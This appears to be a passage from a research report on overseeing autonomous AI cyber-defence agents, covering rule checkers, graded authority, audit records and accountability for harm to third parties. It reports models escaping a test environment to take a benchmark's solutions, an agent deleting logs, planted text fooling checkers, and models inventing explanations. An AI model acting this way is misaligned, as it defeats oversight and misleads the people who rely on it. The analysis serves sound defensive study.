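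A proof about the network also does not establish whether its inputs are true. The one-neuron policy provably ignores weak alerts about important machines, but it will isolate an important machine after a strong false alert.

Formal verification is much further from handling language models. Even one that runs on a single computer can have 14 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the largest network in the competition. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for vehicles, drones and other machines with learned parts. They report that formal verification of large models has severe scaling problems, and that it is hard even to specify what to prove. They prefer to put the model inside a system of smaller parts with explicit interfaces and prove properties of those parts.

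### Behaviour trees

Some cyber-defence researchers already build agents this way, using behaviour trees. A behaviour tree is a branching set of instructions that the agent runs through from the top at every step. Each branch ends in a condition to check or an action to carry out. Potteiger and colleagues explain that each condition or action returns "running", "success" or "failure", and the nodes above use these results to select what to run next.

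For example, a tree might first check whether a machine is on a protected list and, if it is, ask a person what to do. If it is not, a neural network chooses whether to isolate, clean or watch the machine. Anyone who reads the tree can see that the network never decides about a protected machine, whatever it has learned.

*Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (2024) argues for putting learned components inside a behaviour tree because neural networks alone are too opaque to assure. The researchers learn the shape of the tree in a simplified simulation, then train the components inside it. Their agent for the second CAGE challenge has five kinds of action and a condition that selects a strategy. The agent still needs watching at every step, so a follow-up, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024), adds a monitor that flags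 behaviour the researchers don't expect, for human experts to deal with. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) continues the same approach, with learned components still choosing the strategy inside the tree.

A tree can therefore show which decisions the learned components can make, but not whether those decisions are good. There seems to be no published proof that any of these agents meets a specification, although the fixed part of the tree would be a good part to verify first.

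### Checking a plan against response rules

Run-time checking works with any kind of agent. The agent proposes an action, and a separate program lets it go ahead only if the organisation's response rules allow it. Unlike a shield computed from a safety game, this checker doesn't need a model of the attacker. It is usually a short program that always gives the same answer to the same proposal, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than the agent.

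Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, tested such a checker in May 2026 on 200 real incidents from a security team in the financial sector. Two language models each wrote two response plans per incident, 800 in total. They could choose from five actions, which were to collect evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrators' passwords, block an outside address or restore a machine. There were four rules:

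- isolate the machine if the logs show one particular sign of remote control;
- collect evidence before restoring a machine;
- get approval before restoring a machine;
- get approval before isolating a machine.

The checker adds missing required steps and removes unapproved actions. Here are the shares of plans that broke a rule before the checker corrected them.

| Model | Rules left out of the prompt | Rules included in the prompt |
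|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

Telling a model the rules was clearly no substitute for checking its plans. Being told the rules helped GPT-5.2 slightly but made Sonnet 4.6 much worse, for reasons the researchers could not establish. The checker removed 466 unapproved actions, 431 of them restores and 35 isolations. The rules on remote control and evidence never applied, so the study tests only the two approval rules.

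Barbieri and colleagues also found that the checker never removed an action that human analysts had taken in the same incident. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the analysts' records contain no restores, so removing 431 restores could not have conflicted with them. The researchers also had no approval logs and inferred approval from the analysts' recorded work. The checker removed 35 isolations, exactly the number that the models had proposed and the analysts had not carried out, so it probably counted an isolation as approved whenever the analysts had isolated a machine. That record would not be available during a live incident.

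The checker's rules also did not require password resets, so a plan could follow every rule and still leave the intruder with a working password. The models omitted 515 resets that the analysts had carried out, and the checker added none of them.

The models in this study only advise an analyst, who reads the corrected plan before anything happens. With an autonomous agent, nobody would notice if the checker removed something useful. The researchers' program can also hold an unapproved action for a person to decide on. This is safer when someone is available, but at night the intruder may have hours before anyone answers. Many machines have a safe fallback when an action is refused, such as slowing down in the case of a car. A network under attack may have none, because refusing to isolate a computer can do as much harm as isolating it.

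### A closed list of actions

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter design. The language model names a target and chooses from six actions: block an address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a prepared script. It never writes the command itself. Ordinary software checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format, fills in a prepared command and scans the result for anything dangerous. It also limits how many actions it sends at once and how soon it can repeat one against the same target.

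In a test reported in October 2026, the model proposed 41 actions in response to 54 alerts from three simulated attacks. All the actions waited for manual approval, and the researchers carried out none of them.

| Attack | Proposed actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 36 address blocks | Right action and right target |
| Remote control of a machine | 1 process to stop | Right action, wrong target |
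| Use of a stolen account | 4 address blocks | Permitted action, but it left the account enabled |

Koutidis and colleagues count both kinds of error as contained. They explain that the format check would have rejected the wrong target because the model had copied text from the wrong field instead of giving a process number. But if the model had given the number of a different process, the check would have passed it because the format would have been correct.

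The four blocks in the last row were on the list and correctly formatted, so the design would not have stopped them. The intruder could have signed in again from another address, and any innocent users who shared the blocked address would have lost access too. The design only limits the model's mistakes to six kinds that the owner accepted in advance.

The researchers also put a filter in front of the model to catch instructions that attackers plant in logs. It caught 94.5% of 200 test cases, compared with 25% for the model alone, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. But the filter is also a language model, so it offers no guarantee. It also raised the median time per request from 0.3 to 14 seconds. The closed list still applies to any planted instructions the filter misses.

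### Rules that depend on what happened earlier

Many response rules concern the order of events, such as "delete a file only if somebody has approved deleting it". Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote rules like this in a logic that can refer to the past. In slightly simplified form, one of them is

always, for every *a*: destructive(*a*) → once approved(*a*),

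which means that any destructive action on *a* must follow an approval for *a*. Four similar rules cover disabling protections, moving money, sending data out and changing device settings.

The October 2026 study applied these rules to recordings of general-purpose agents, such as those that handle email and bank payments. None of the agents defended a network. In one collection, the rules flagged 347 of 483 attacks (71.8%). In another, they flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. At those rates, if one run in a hundred were an attack, about 2% of the flagged runs would be attacks. Kekatos and colleagues therefore call the rules a "triage filter, not a gate".

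The main cause was that the second collection recorded no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action regardless of what had come before. Rules that could use the history did better. Flagging only payments to people who hadn't appeared in the account's earlier records reduced false flags on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced detection from 79% to 70%. There were only 25 harmless runs, but a larger comparison across many models confirmed the improvement.

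In 52% of the successful attacks in the second collection, a rule flagged something before the last harmful step, usually only one step earlier. Such a warning might help if the checker could block actions, but not if people consulted it only afterwards.

An attacker who can write to the history can also mislead the checker. The researchers showed that planted text could make the payment rule treat an unknown recipient as known in 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Trusting only the answers to lookups the agent had made itself prevented this without reducing detection. A cyber-defence agent would need the same protection, because intruders can often write to the logs it reads.

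### When every rule allows a wrong action

Suppose a firm lets its agent isolate office laptops without approval, as long as it has read an alert about the laptop in the past ten minutes and isolates no more than three an hour. One morning a clerk installs new accounting software that contacts dozens of other machines. The detector raises an alert, and the agent reads it and isolates the laptop. The checker correctly allows this, because isolation is a permitted action, the laptop is not protected, the alert is recent and this is the first isolation of the hour. But the software was harmless, and the clerk loses a morning's work.

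The firm can't fix this with a rule to isolate only compromised laptops. To apply that rule, the checker would need a way to identify compromised laptops, and the agent could use the same method. With the detector from the base-rate example, about ten in every eleven isolations would be wrongful, and all of them could comply with the rules.

| Error | Can a run-time check exclude it? |
|---|---|
| An action that is not on the list | Yes |
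| Isolation of a protected machine | Yes, if the protected list is up to date |
| Too many isolations at once | Yes |
| Action without the required approval | Yes, if the approval record is reliable |
| Isolation of a permitted machine on a false alert | No |
| A valid target, but the wrong one | No |
| Failure to contain an intruder | Only in situations that a rule describes |

A check can still limit the total harm from the errors it misses, as a cap on disabled accounts does. If the agent can isolate only three laptops an hour and staff release wrongly isolated ones within four hours, at most about twelve will be wrongly offline at any time. But in a real attack on 40 laptops, the agent would need about 13 hours to isolate them all.

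### Who vouches for the rules

A checker can establish that an action follows the rules, but not that the rules are good. In the study by Kekatos and colleagues, four monitoring programs, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged exactly the same 347 attacks. The programs were therefore almost certainly applying the rules as written, yet the rules still flagged 29.3% of harmless runs elsewhere.

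Small errors in a rule are easy to miss. Kekatos and colleagues used keywords to recognise approvals, and one of them, "ack", also matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection in the second collection from 61.6% to 70.1%. In a live checker, the same error could have let an agent act without approval.

Software can find some faults in a set of rules. The SOCpilot checker, for instance, rejects rules that contradict each other about which action comes first. Testing the rules on old incidents can show what they would have blocked. After an audit of the 200 incidents in SOCpilot suggested that isolation should need approval, the researchers reviewed that rule and added it. But only people can confirm that a rule reflects what the organisation and those it affects can tolerate, so it matters who writes the response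 rules.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that language models could draft such specifications if someone independently checks the drafts against the system's requirements and observed behaviour. Without that check, a model's error about the hospital's priorities could appear in both the plan and the rules meant to catch it.

### Is a narrow list enough?

Koutidis and colleagues argue that an AI agent is safe to act on its own only if its designers narrow what it can read, write and do. They point out that security standards for industrial control systems already restrict automatic responses to actions that operators have vetted. An agent with a short list of permitted actions still has to judge when to act and against which machine. Learned policies have always chosen from a fixed list, such as the 158 actions in the second CAGE challenge. In the stolen-account test, the right action was on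 the list but the model didn't choose it, so a longer list would not have helped.

The opposing argument is that the best response may be one that nobody thought to list. In the hospital ransomware example, the best response might be to block only file transfers, which is on neither study's list. Koutidis and colleagues concede that their list favours containment over repairs such as installing a fix or undoing a change, which would need either more options or a person's approval. Tighter rules also make an agent more like a playbook, and if they permit only one response to each alert, the firm might as well use a playbook.

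The two sides are partly thinking of different jobs. For isolating office laptops and suspending ordinary accounts, a short list with a limit on the number of actions is probably enough, because staff can reverse each mistake and the limit caps the total harm. For a hospital's servers, a short list may force the agent to choose between two harmful actions. There the agent would do better to propose responses outside the list and wait for a person to approve them, even though this is slower. Neither SOCpilot nor the study by Koutidis and colleagues carried out any containment actions, so no one has yet measured how much a narrow list weakens the defence during a real attack.

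## Authority to act and the record of each action

A run-time check can confirm that an action follows the response rules, but someone must first decide which actions those rules let the agent take alone. Authority is advance permission to take certain actions without asking. Supervision and review both depend on it because in both cases the agent acts before a person has looked at the incident.

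An agent's authority is different from its ability, which is whatever its accounts and tools let it do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cybersecurity agencies from five countries wrote together, gives an invented example in which a company lets a software-update agent change any file on its machines. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its access allows it to, although nobody at the company had decided it should have that power.

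An agent's authority to act also doesn't determine who should answer, in law or otherwise, for any harm it causes. The agent that isolated a clerk's laptop over harmless accounting software acted within its authority, but the clerk still lost a morning's work.

### Grading authority

An organisation can authorise an agent to take some actions but not others. In their guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For containment, it helps to split impact into the importance of the asset and the number of people affected.

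| Action | Can staff reverse it? | Importance of the asset | People affected | Reasonable authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock one account | Yes, within minutes of noticing | Usually low | One | Act alone and tell the owner whom to contact |
| Isolate a server | They can reconnect it, but may not recover lost work | Medium to high | Everyone who uses the server | Act alone only on servers listed in advance |
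| Cut a site off from the internet | Perhaps only by going there | High | Everyone at the site and everyone it serves | Ask a named person first |

An agent's authority to take an action should depend on the worst of the action's three ratings, which cover reversibility, importance and the number of people affected at that moment. Suppose a firm rates each from 1 (minor) to 3 (serious). Locking an ordinary account gets 1 on all three. Locking the account that runs the payroll might get 3 for importance and 1 for the other two. The average is only 1.7, but the firm would probably want a person to approve the action because of the 3. The firm can also cap the total number of actions to limit their combined effect, which ratings of single actions miss. Each lock in a run of 500, for example, would be minor by itself.

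Ratings also go out of date. A test server that the agent may isolate freely could become the payroll server next month. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about systems that check permissions only at start-up and keep relying on the result.

### The argument from speed

The case for letting an agent act without approval rests on three premises:

1. Attacks move faster than people can respond.
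2. Delay costs more than a mistaken containment.
3. Staff can undo mistakes.

If all three are true of an action, waiting for approval gains little and risks a lot.

Government agencies are the main source for the claim about speed. SecurityBrief UK reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees machine-speed attacks as a growing challenge to security teams that rely on people. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI asked its models to complete a benchmark of hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use, to obtain the benchmark's solution.

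In an earlier forecast, the NCSC judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely up to 2027 and expected skilled attackers to stay involved. The OpenAI test suggests that forecast was too cautious about what models can do, although it does not show that criminals already attack this way. The Australian account shows that software can link the steps of an attack without a person, but it gives no timings.

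The Swedish range study suggests that people can sometimes keep up, since its five human defenders reduced the damage Lore did. But many organisations have nobody watching overnight, when even a slow attack can outpace the staff.

A security specialist quoted by SecurityBrief UK objects that, according to the NCSC, many attacks still succeed because of outdated systems and late security updates. Fixing those weaknesses would prevent some intrusions, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to wait for approval once an intruder is inside.

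### What practitioners think of a wrongly locked account

Security staff disagree about whether delay does more harm than error. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, published in August 2026, reports video interviews with 25 people from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. The participants were seven analysts, nine security engineers, three people who test defences by attacking them, and six managers or security chiefs. In interviews averaging 79 minutes, they listed uses for language models, sketched an ideal workflow, argued against their own design and rated five risks. Two researchers coded each transcript independently and settled their differences.

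One analyst warned that automated response was too risky. Another thought acting late was the greater danger, saying, "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal", because an administrator could unlock it the next day.

The two analysts may have had different actions in mind, since the first was speaking of automated actions in general and the second of locking a single account. A manager in the same study worried about a model blocking a legitimate partner's domain or isolating a critical server, which are much bigger errors than locking an account. The first analyst also works for a company that monitors other organisations' networks, so mistakes there would affect customers, while the second works in-house. Waiting until the next day is also a significant problem for a nurse locked out at the start of a night shift.

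The study is good evidence that experienced staff hold both views, but it can't show how common either is. All the participants were volunteers who had used language models, most worked in Western Europe, and ten came through the researchers' own contacts.

A rough calculation shows when each analyst would be right. Let *p* be the probability that the target is compromised, *d* the damage an intruder does per minute, *w* the number of minutes until a person answers, and *C* the loss from containing something healthy. If the person always judges correctly, acting at once is better than asking when

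*p* × *d* × *w* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose *d* is £100 a minute and someone answers within ten minutes. If wrongly locking an account costs £60, the agent should act alone whenever *p* is above about 6%. If wrongly isolating a server costs £20,000, it should ask first unless *p* is above 95%. At night, when nobody will answer for eight hours, the server threshold falls to 29%. An organisation could therefore reasonably give the same agent more authority at night than during the day, or pay someone to answer its requests overnight.

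### Which mistakes staff can undo

Staff can usually reverse the containment, but not all of its effects. Reconnecting a hospital's records server does not make up for the hours doctors worked without it. Staff also can't reverse a mistake until somebody notices it, and if the agent locks an account on Friday evening, the account's owner may not find out until Monday.

Some actions remove the means of reversing them. The demonstration against Microsoft's software disabled the accounts of the administrators who would have restored everyone else's. Cutting a site off from the internet can have the same effect if the only people able to reconnect it work remotely.

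Rebuilding a machine is harder to reverse than isolating it, because wiping the disk can destroy files and evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) accepts automated recovery but calls for a person to approve destructive or irreversible changes, such as restoring a system or rolling back data.

Speed is therefore a good reason to let an agent lock an ordinary account without waiting for approval, but a poor reason to let it cut off a site. For a server, the strength of the argument depends mostly on how long a person would take to answer and what the server's users lose in the meantime.

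### What official guidance allows

National agencies have mostly reached the same compromise. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on cyber defence recommends limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". The guidance also has Canadian, British and New Zealand co-authors, according to NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence*. It suggests that when many incidents happen at once, AI could run several playbooks in parallel at machine speed while people oversee high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, the AI would propose containment for a person to review.

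The same guidance recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating a laptop changes the state of the network, but it is also narrow and reversible, and a firm could approve it in advance. A firm can't tell from these two recommendations alone whether its agent may isolate the laptop without asking.

The five-country guidance on agents, from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, is stricter, but it covers agents of every kind. It recommends using them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out isolating an important server. It also recommends that people, rather than the agent, decide when the agent needs approval, and that by default an agent stop and consult a person when it is uncertain. That default is sensible for an agent that pays invoices but risky for a defender, which is uncertain most of the time, because the intruder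 can carry on while it waits.

Industrial systems need more care because a network action can stop a pump or a production line. The US standards institute's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) tells owners to be cautious with network monitoring tools, some of which offer automated response, because these tools can directly affect whether the process keeps running. It adds that responding to an incident may mean shutting down a process or disconnecting communications, and that people need to understand the effects. For the many industrial sites that are remote and unstaffed, it suggests building in a way to limit harm until staff arrive, such as remote shutdown or disconnection. It does not settle whether software may trigger that shutdown by itself.

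Other agencies concentrate on keeping control of the agent. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government bodies to let humans intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions and to document who is accountable for autonomous decisions. DIGIT reports that the NCSC advises organisations to write down what is in and out of an agent's scope before they deploy it. In August 2026 the NCSC also called for an emergency shutdown, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. An organisation using a defence agent would have to decide what such a shutdown does to machines that are already isolated. Releasing them all could let an intruder back in, while leaving them isolated would prolong the disruption to any machine isolated by mistake.

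### Do existing rules assume a human decision?

Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) argue in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* that most existing rules were written for cases where a person sees an incident, weighs the options and authorises a response. In their example of an electricity grid, defence software may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading, while the procedures for authorising this take minutes or longer. They call this mismatch the "governance latency gap".

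They argue that several familiar requirements stop working if nobody decides at the moment of action. Investigators look for the person who made the decision and find only designers, suppliers and operators who each settled part of it earlier. Notifying others before taking a serious step becomes impossible. Nobody can follow the reasoning as it happens, so transparency has to come from records.

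Their solution is to move the decision forward in time. An "autonomy envelope" lists what the software may do alone, which assets it may never touch, and how long an action may last unless a person renews it. An escalation rule then says when the software has to involve a person. In outline, it must do so if

*t* > *T*, or confidence < τ_C, or risk > τ_R, or externality > τ_X,

where *t* is the time elapsed, *T* is a time limit, and each τ is a threshold that people set beforehand. "Externality" means effects on other organisations. If any one condition holds, the software asks for authorisation or falls back to a mode with less authority.

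The May 2026 guidance on cyber defence weakens the claim that existing rules assume a person is involved at the moment of action, because a "preapproved" action is one that people authorised earlier. Yazdinejad and colleagues examined frameworks from the G7, the OECD, the United Nations and the US standards institute, but do not discuss that guidance. Their claim that such frameworks lack operational detail is better supported, since the May guidance does not explain how to set thresholds or time limits either.

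Their escalation rule also brings back part of the problem it is meant to solve. If isolating the substation would affect a neighbouring grid, the rule requires a person to authorise it. Nobody can do that within milliseconds, so in practice the software would have to leave the substation connected. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance whether a spreading failure or an unauthorised effect on the neighbour is worse.

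### When approval becomes a formality

Requiring human approval protects others only if the person approving has time to consider each request. Suppose the network in the base-rate example records its million events in one day, and the agent asks for approval for every event the detector flags. Staff would receive about 1,100 requests that day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 92 hours, or more than eleven eight-hour shifts.

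About 91% of those requests would be mistaken, so an analyst who refused them all unread would usually be right but would miss every attack. A more accurate agent encourages analysts to approve requests unread. If 95% of its requests are right, careful checking changes the answer only one time in twenty, and an analyst with a long queue has little reason to keep checking.

A manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* expected staff to see that the model works, skip one review because it is easier, then skip more, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output. They and others blamed time pressure, fatigue and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when a person shares a decision with software. In almost all the interviews, participants rated over-reliance the highest of the five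 risks.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. It consists of what people said about language models in general, and the researchers did not measure how often anyone approved a bad containment request. They propose an experiment in which senior and junior analysts sort alerts under time pressure, with and without a model's help. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also list "oversight fatigue" as a risk but give no measurements.

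Most participants also wanted language models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. That would reduce missed attacks only if people kept checking, and it would lengthen the queue of requests awaiting approval. Grading the agent's authority helps, because an agent that may lock ordinary accounts without approval leaves its supervisors more time to review requests that affect servers. A security team could also test its analysts by adding a few plainly wrong requests to the queue and counting how many they approve.

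### What a record must hold

When an agent acts without approval, or with approval given without thought, a good record is the only way to find out whether the decision was reasonable. If the hospital's agent isolated the records server at 2.11 a.m., a reviewer would need five things to judge that decision.

| The record shows | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent saw | The alert and connection log, exactly as it received them | Reviewers judge the decision by facts that emerged later |
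| What it proposed | Isolate the records server | A dangerous proposal that the checker blocked goes unnoticed |
| What the software executed | Isolation complete at 2.11 | Reviewers count an order that never took effect |
| Which rule allowed it | Rule 14, version 3 | Reviewers can't tell a bad decision from a bad rule |
| Who set that rule | The head of security, in March, with reasons | Nobody can explain why the hospital accepted the risk |

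CAGE 4's simulator logged a discarded order as sleep, so its records did not clearly separate what an agent proposed from what it executed. The last two rows are easy to neglect because they concern decisions that people made months earlier. If the agent followed rule 14 correctly and the result was still bad, the hospital needs to change the rule.

Yazdinejad and colleagues add that the record should identify the versions of the model and the rules, and that an outside party should be able to verify it. Some agents need a further entry. Mujtaba and colleagues designed an agent that lets operators change the balance between priorities during an incident without retraining, so a reviewer would have to know what balance was in force at 2.11 and who had chosen it.

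The record should also cover decisions to do nothing. If the agent looks at an alert and leaves the server connected, investigators who have only a log of containment actions can't tell whether it misjudged the evidence or never received it.

Records are evidence only if neither the agent nor the intruder can alter them. Guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Stouffer and colleagues point out that a device with an inaccurate clock puts the wrong time on its log entries, which could make it look as if the agent acted before the alert arrived. They also note that staff on industrial systems often share login details, so a log may show that somebody approved an action but not who.

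Language-model agents produce long, repetitive records in which reviewers can struggle to find what matters, so more logging does not necessarily make a decision easier to reconstruct. Running the agent again cannot replace a record, because the same prompt can lead to a different action.

### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

Stouffer and colleagues suggest interviewing staff after an incident if taking notes during it would have slowed the response. Investigators can ask a language model the same questions, but its answers are much weaker evidence. The model generates an explanation as it does any other text, by producing words that plausibly follow what came before. If someone asks at 9 a.m. why it isolated a server at 2.11 a.m., it has no memory of the computation that led to the action, so it generates a reason that fits whatever log it is given.

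An explanation that the model writes before acting is somewhat better evidence, because the text can influence the model's next action. It can still leave out the factor that decided the action. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, developers typically train these models to produce text that people rate highly, and the models may make up plausible details when they lack knowledge. An agent may also draw on what it learned in training without making that clear, even when it has looked up real records.

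An engineer interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* said that models can give plausible reasoning for a wrong answer, and an analyst warned that the sources they cite aren't always reliable. A persuasive explanation may therefore make a tired reviewer more likely to approve a mistake.

Explanations are still useful as leads. If the agent writes that it isolated the server because of a connection at 2.06, an investigator can check the connection log for that entry. The five-country guidance recommends comparing an agent's reports with independent system logs in this way. A match shows that the connection happened, but not that it caused the decision.

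To test whether the connection caused the isolation, investigators could run the same version of the model on the stored evidence many times, with and without the connection. If the model isolates the server in 45 of 50 runs with the connection and 44 of 50 without it, the connection was probably not the reason, even if the model said it was. If it isolates the server in only 5 of 50 runs without the connection, the model's explanation is much more credible. Investigators would need the exact evidence the agent saw and access to the same model, which the supplier may have withdrawn by the time anyone complains.

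## Accountability for harm to third parties

Rerunning a model on stored evidence may show investigators why an agent cut something off. Someone must still decide who is accountable for the harm, which is hardest when the people harmed have never dealt with the agent's owner.

In a hypothetical case, a managed security provider, which monitors other organisations' networks for a fee, runs one agent for 300 clients. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, the agent detects hundreds of password guesses from one internet address against one client, a chain of pharmacies. It blocks the address for all 300 clients, as its response rules allow.

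The address belongs to a hosting company that uses it for the websites and ordering systems of 60 small firms. An intruder has taken over one firm's website and is guessing passwords from there. The other 59 firms are not involved. One of them is a courier that gets much of its work from the provider's clients, and those clients' orders now fail without explanation. At 10 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours after the block began, someone at the provider lifts it. By then the 59 firms have lost £30,000 between them, including £12,000 lost by the courier.

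A test might not count this block as an error. The address was the source of an attack, so blocking it doesn't fit the usual definition of wrongful containment.

### Causing harm, answering for it and paying for it

The block caused the courier's loss in the sense that the orders would have arrived without it. The intruder also caused the loss, as did the hosting company by putting 60 firms behind one address. Identifying these causes doesn't settle who should do anything about the loss.

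A party is answerable if it owes the people it harmed an explanation and some effort to put things right. The provider is answerable to the courier even if its staff did nothing wrong, because only the provider can explain the block and lift it. Legal liability is narrower and applies only if a court could order the party to pay, so the provider may owe the courier an explanation but no money. A party can also be liable for a mistake it didn't make, as an employer may be when only its employee was at fault.

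Writers on the subject use "accountability" and "responsibility" differently. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, uses "responsibility" for being bound by an obligation and "accountability" for the procedures that enforce it. In everyday use, an accountable firm both explains its actions and bears the consequences.

### Four kinds of outsider

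| Outsider | Example | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of the defended organisation | A patient who can't collect a prescription because the agent isolated the pharmacy's server | With the pharmacy |
| Connected partner | A wholesaler whose link to the pharmacies the agent cuts | Usually with the pharmacy |
| Tenant of shared infrastructure | The courier | None with the provider or the pharmacy |
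| Owner of a compromised machine elsewhere | The firm whose website the intruder took over | None with the provider or the pharmacy |

Partners are in the best position because they can negotiate terms beforehand, such as a phone call before anyone cuts the link. Patients lack this bargaining power but know whom to complain to, while the courier may not know that the provider exists.

The owner of the hijacked website is a victim of the intruder. Blocking the site was justified, but the owner still loses business, and the failed connections may be their first sign of trouble. Some defenders would like to log in to the site's server to clean it or shut it down, which is very different from refusing its traffic.

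The courier example is hypothetical, but automated blocking has hit shared addresses in practice. Italy's Piracy Shield lets rights holders report addresses that carry pirated broadcasts, which internet providers must then block within 30 minutes. In February 2024 it blocked an address belonging to Cloudflare, which puts many websites behind shared addresses, and unrelated sites became unreachable in Italy. The episode is evidence of the harm that fast blocking can do, but not of how well agents choose what to block, because people chose the address and did so to enforce copyright.

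### What each company controlled and could foresee

Four companies had some part in the courier's loss.

| Company | What it controlled | What it could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy chain | Whether to hire the provider, and which response rules to accept | That blocks would sometimes stop wanted traffic, though not whose |
| The provider | Copying each block to 300 clients, how long blocks last, who works at weekends | That some blocked addresses would be shared, since its own logs show past blocks |
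| The agent's developer | Which actions the agent can take and what it checks first | How often the agent blocked shared addresses in testing, if anyone tested that |
| The model's developer | How it trained the model and what it told buyers about its limits | That the model would sometimes choose too broad a response, but nothing about this network |

None of them could have named the courier in advance. The provider, however, could have predicted that something like this would happen. Suppose the agent blocks 1,000 addresses a month and 2% of them are shared with harmless businesses. The provider should then expect about 20 such blocks a month, and the chance of a month without any is

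0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000002,

or two in a billion, if each block is independent of the others.

### The responsibility-gap argument

A well-known philosophical argument implies that nobody is to blame for a loss like the courier's. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from how people ordinarily assign blame for machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible, because the operator knew from the manual what to expect. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. In both cases, the responsible party had control, which for Matthias means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.

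Matthias argues that learning machines take this control away from everyone. In one example, an office lift that adapts to traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting at great cost. The owner gave no order that caused the delay, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings since installation.

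In short form, the argument is:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if that person could control or foresee it.
2. Nobody could control or foresee this particular act of the machine.
3. Therefore nobody is to blame for the harm.

Matthias thinks society can't simply give up such machines, because they do jobs that simpler programs can't. People also can't check every action, since a machine that needed an expert beside it would save no work. Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), and added that nobody can meaningfully punish the machine itself.

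Parts of Matthias's argument fit cyber-defence agents well, because neural networks are opaque and containment is often too fast for a supervisor to stop. But the argument relies heavily on machines that keep learning in use, as the lift did. Most of the defence agents that researchers have tested stop learning before deployment, so their developers can test the final version thousands of times before release, although it may still surprise them on a new network.

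### Must someone have controlled the act?

The law often makes people pay for harm they did not control. An employer pays when its van driver carelessly hits a cyclist, however well the employer chose and trained the driver. Matthias could accept this, and mentions in a footnote that societies use insurance and taxes to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. The courier might then get its money back even though nobody could fairly be blamed for the loss.

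But the premise is doubtful for blame too, because a person can control a risk without controlling each act. People blame an owner who lets a dog with a history of biting run loose in a park, even though the owner can't predict whom it will bite. Although the provider never picked out the courier's address, it decided to copy every block to 300 clients and to leave blocks in place all weekend.

The gap is most serious in criminal law. Jain explains that a war crime requires culpability, or a guilty mind, which an algorithm lacks. Where no guilty person exists, Jain suggests, it may be better to hold the warring parties responsible than to insist on a criminal conviction. Likewise, the courier does not need a guilty individual if it can make a claim against a company.

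### Do error rates make the harm foreseeable?

Tests such as OpenSec have measured how often language models take containment action against the wrong target. Once such figures are public, a provider can hardly claim that this kind of mistake was unexpected.

Matthias anticipated this reply and rejected it. He argues that even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, that figure is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to assign responsibility. He is right that the provider cannot predict from a rate which block will go wrong, but it is an open question whether the provider must be able to predict this to be blamed.

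English and Scottish courts have long held that a defendant can be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm even if the way it happened was unforeseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole unattended in the evening with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even if the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, the provider needed to foresee only that its agent would cut off harmless businesses that share an address.

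Published rates are limited evidence of foresight, and OpenSec's don't cover blocks on shared addresses. A court would probably learn more from the provider's own logs.

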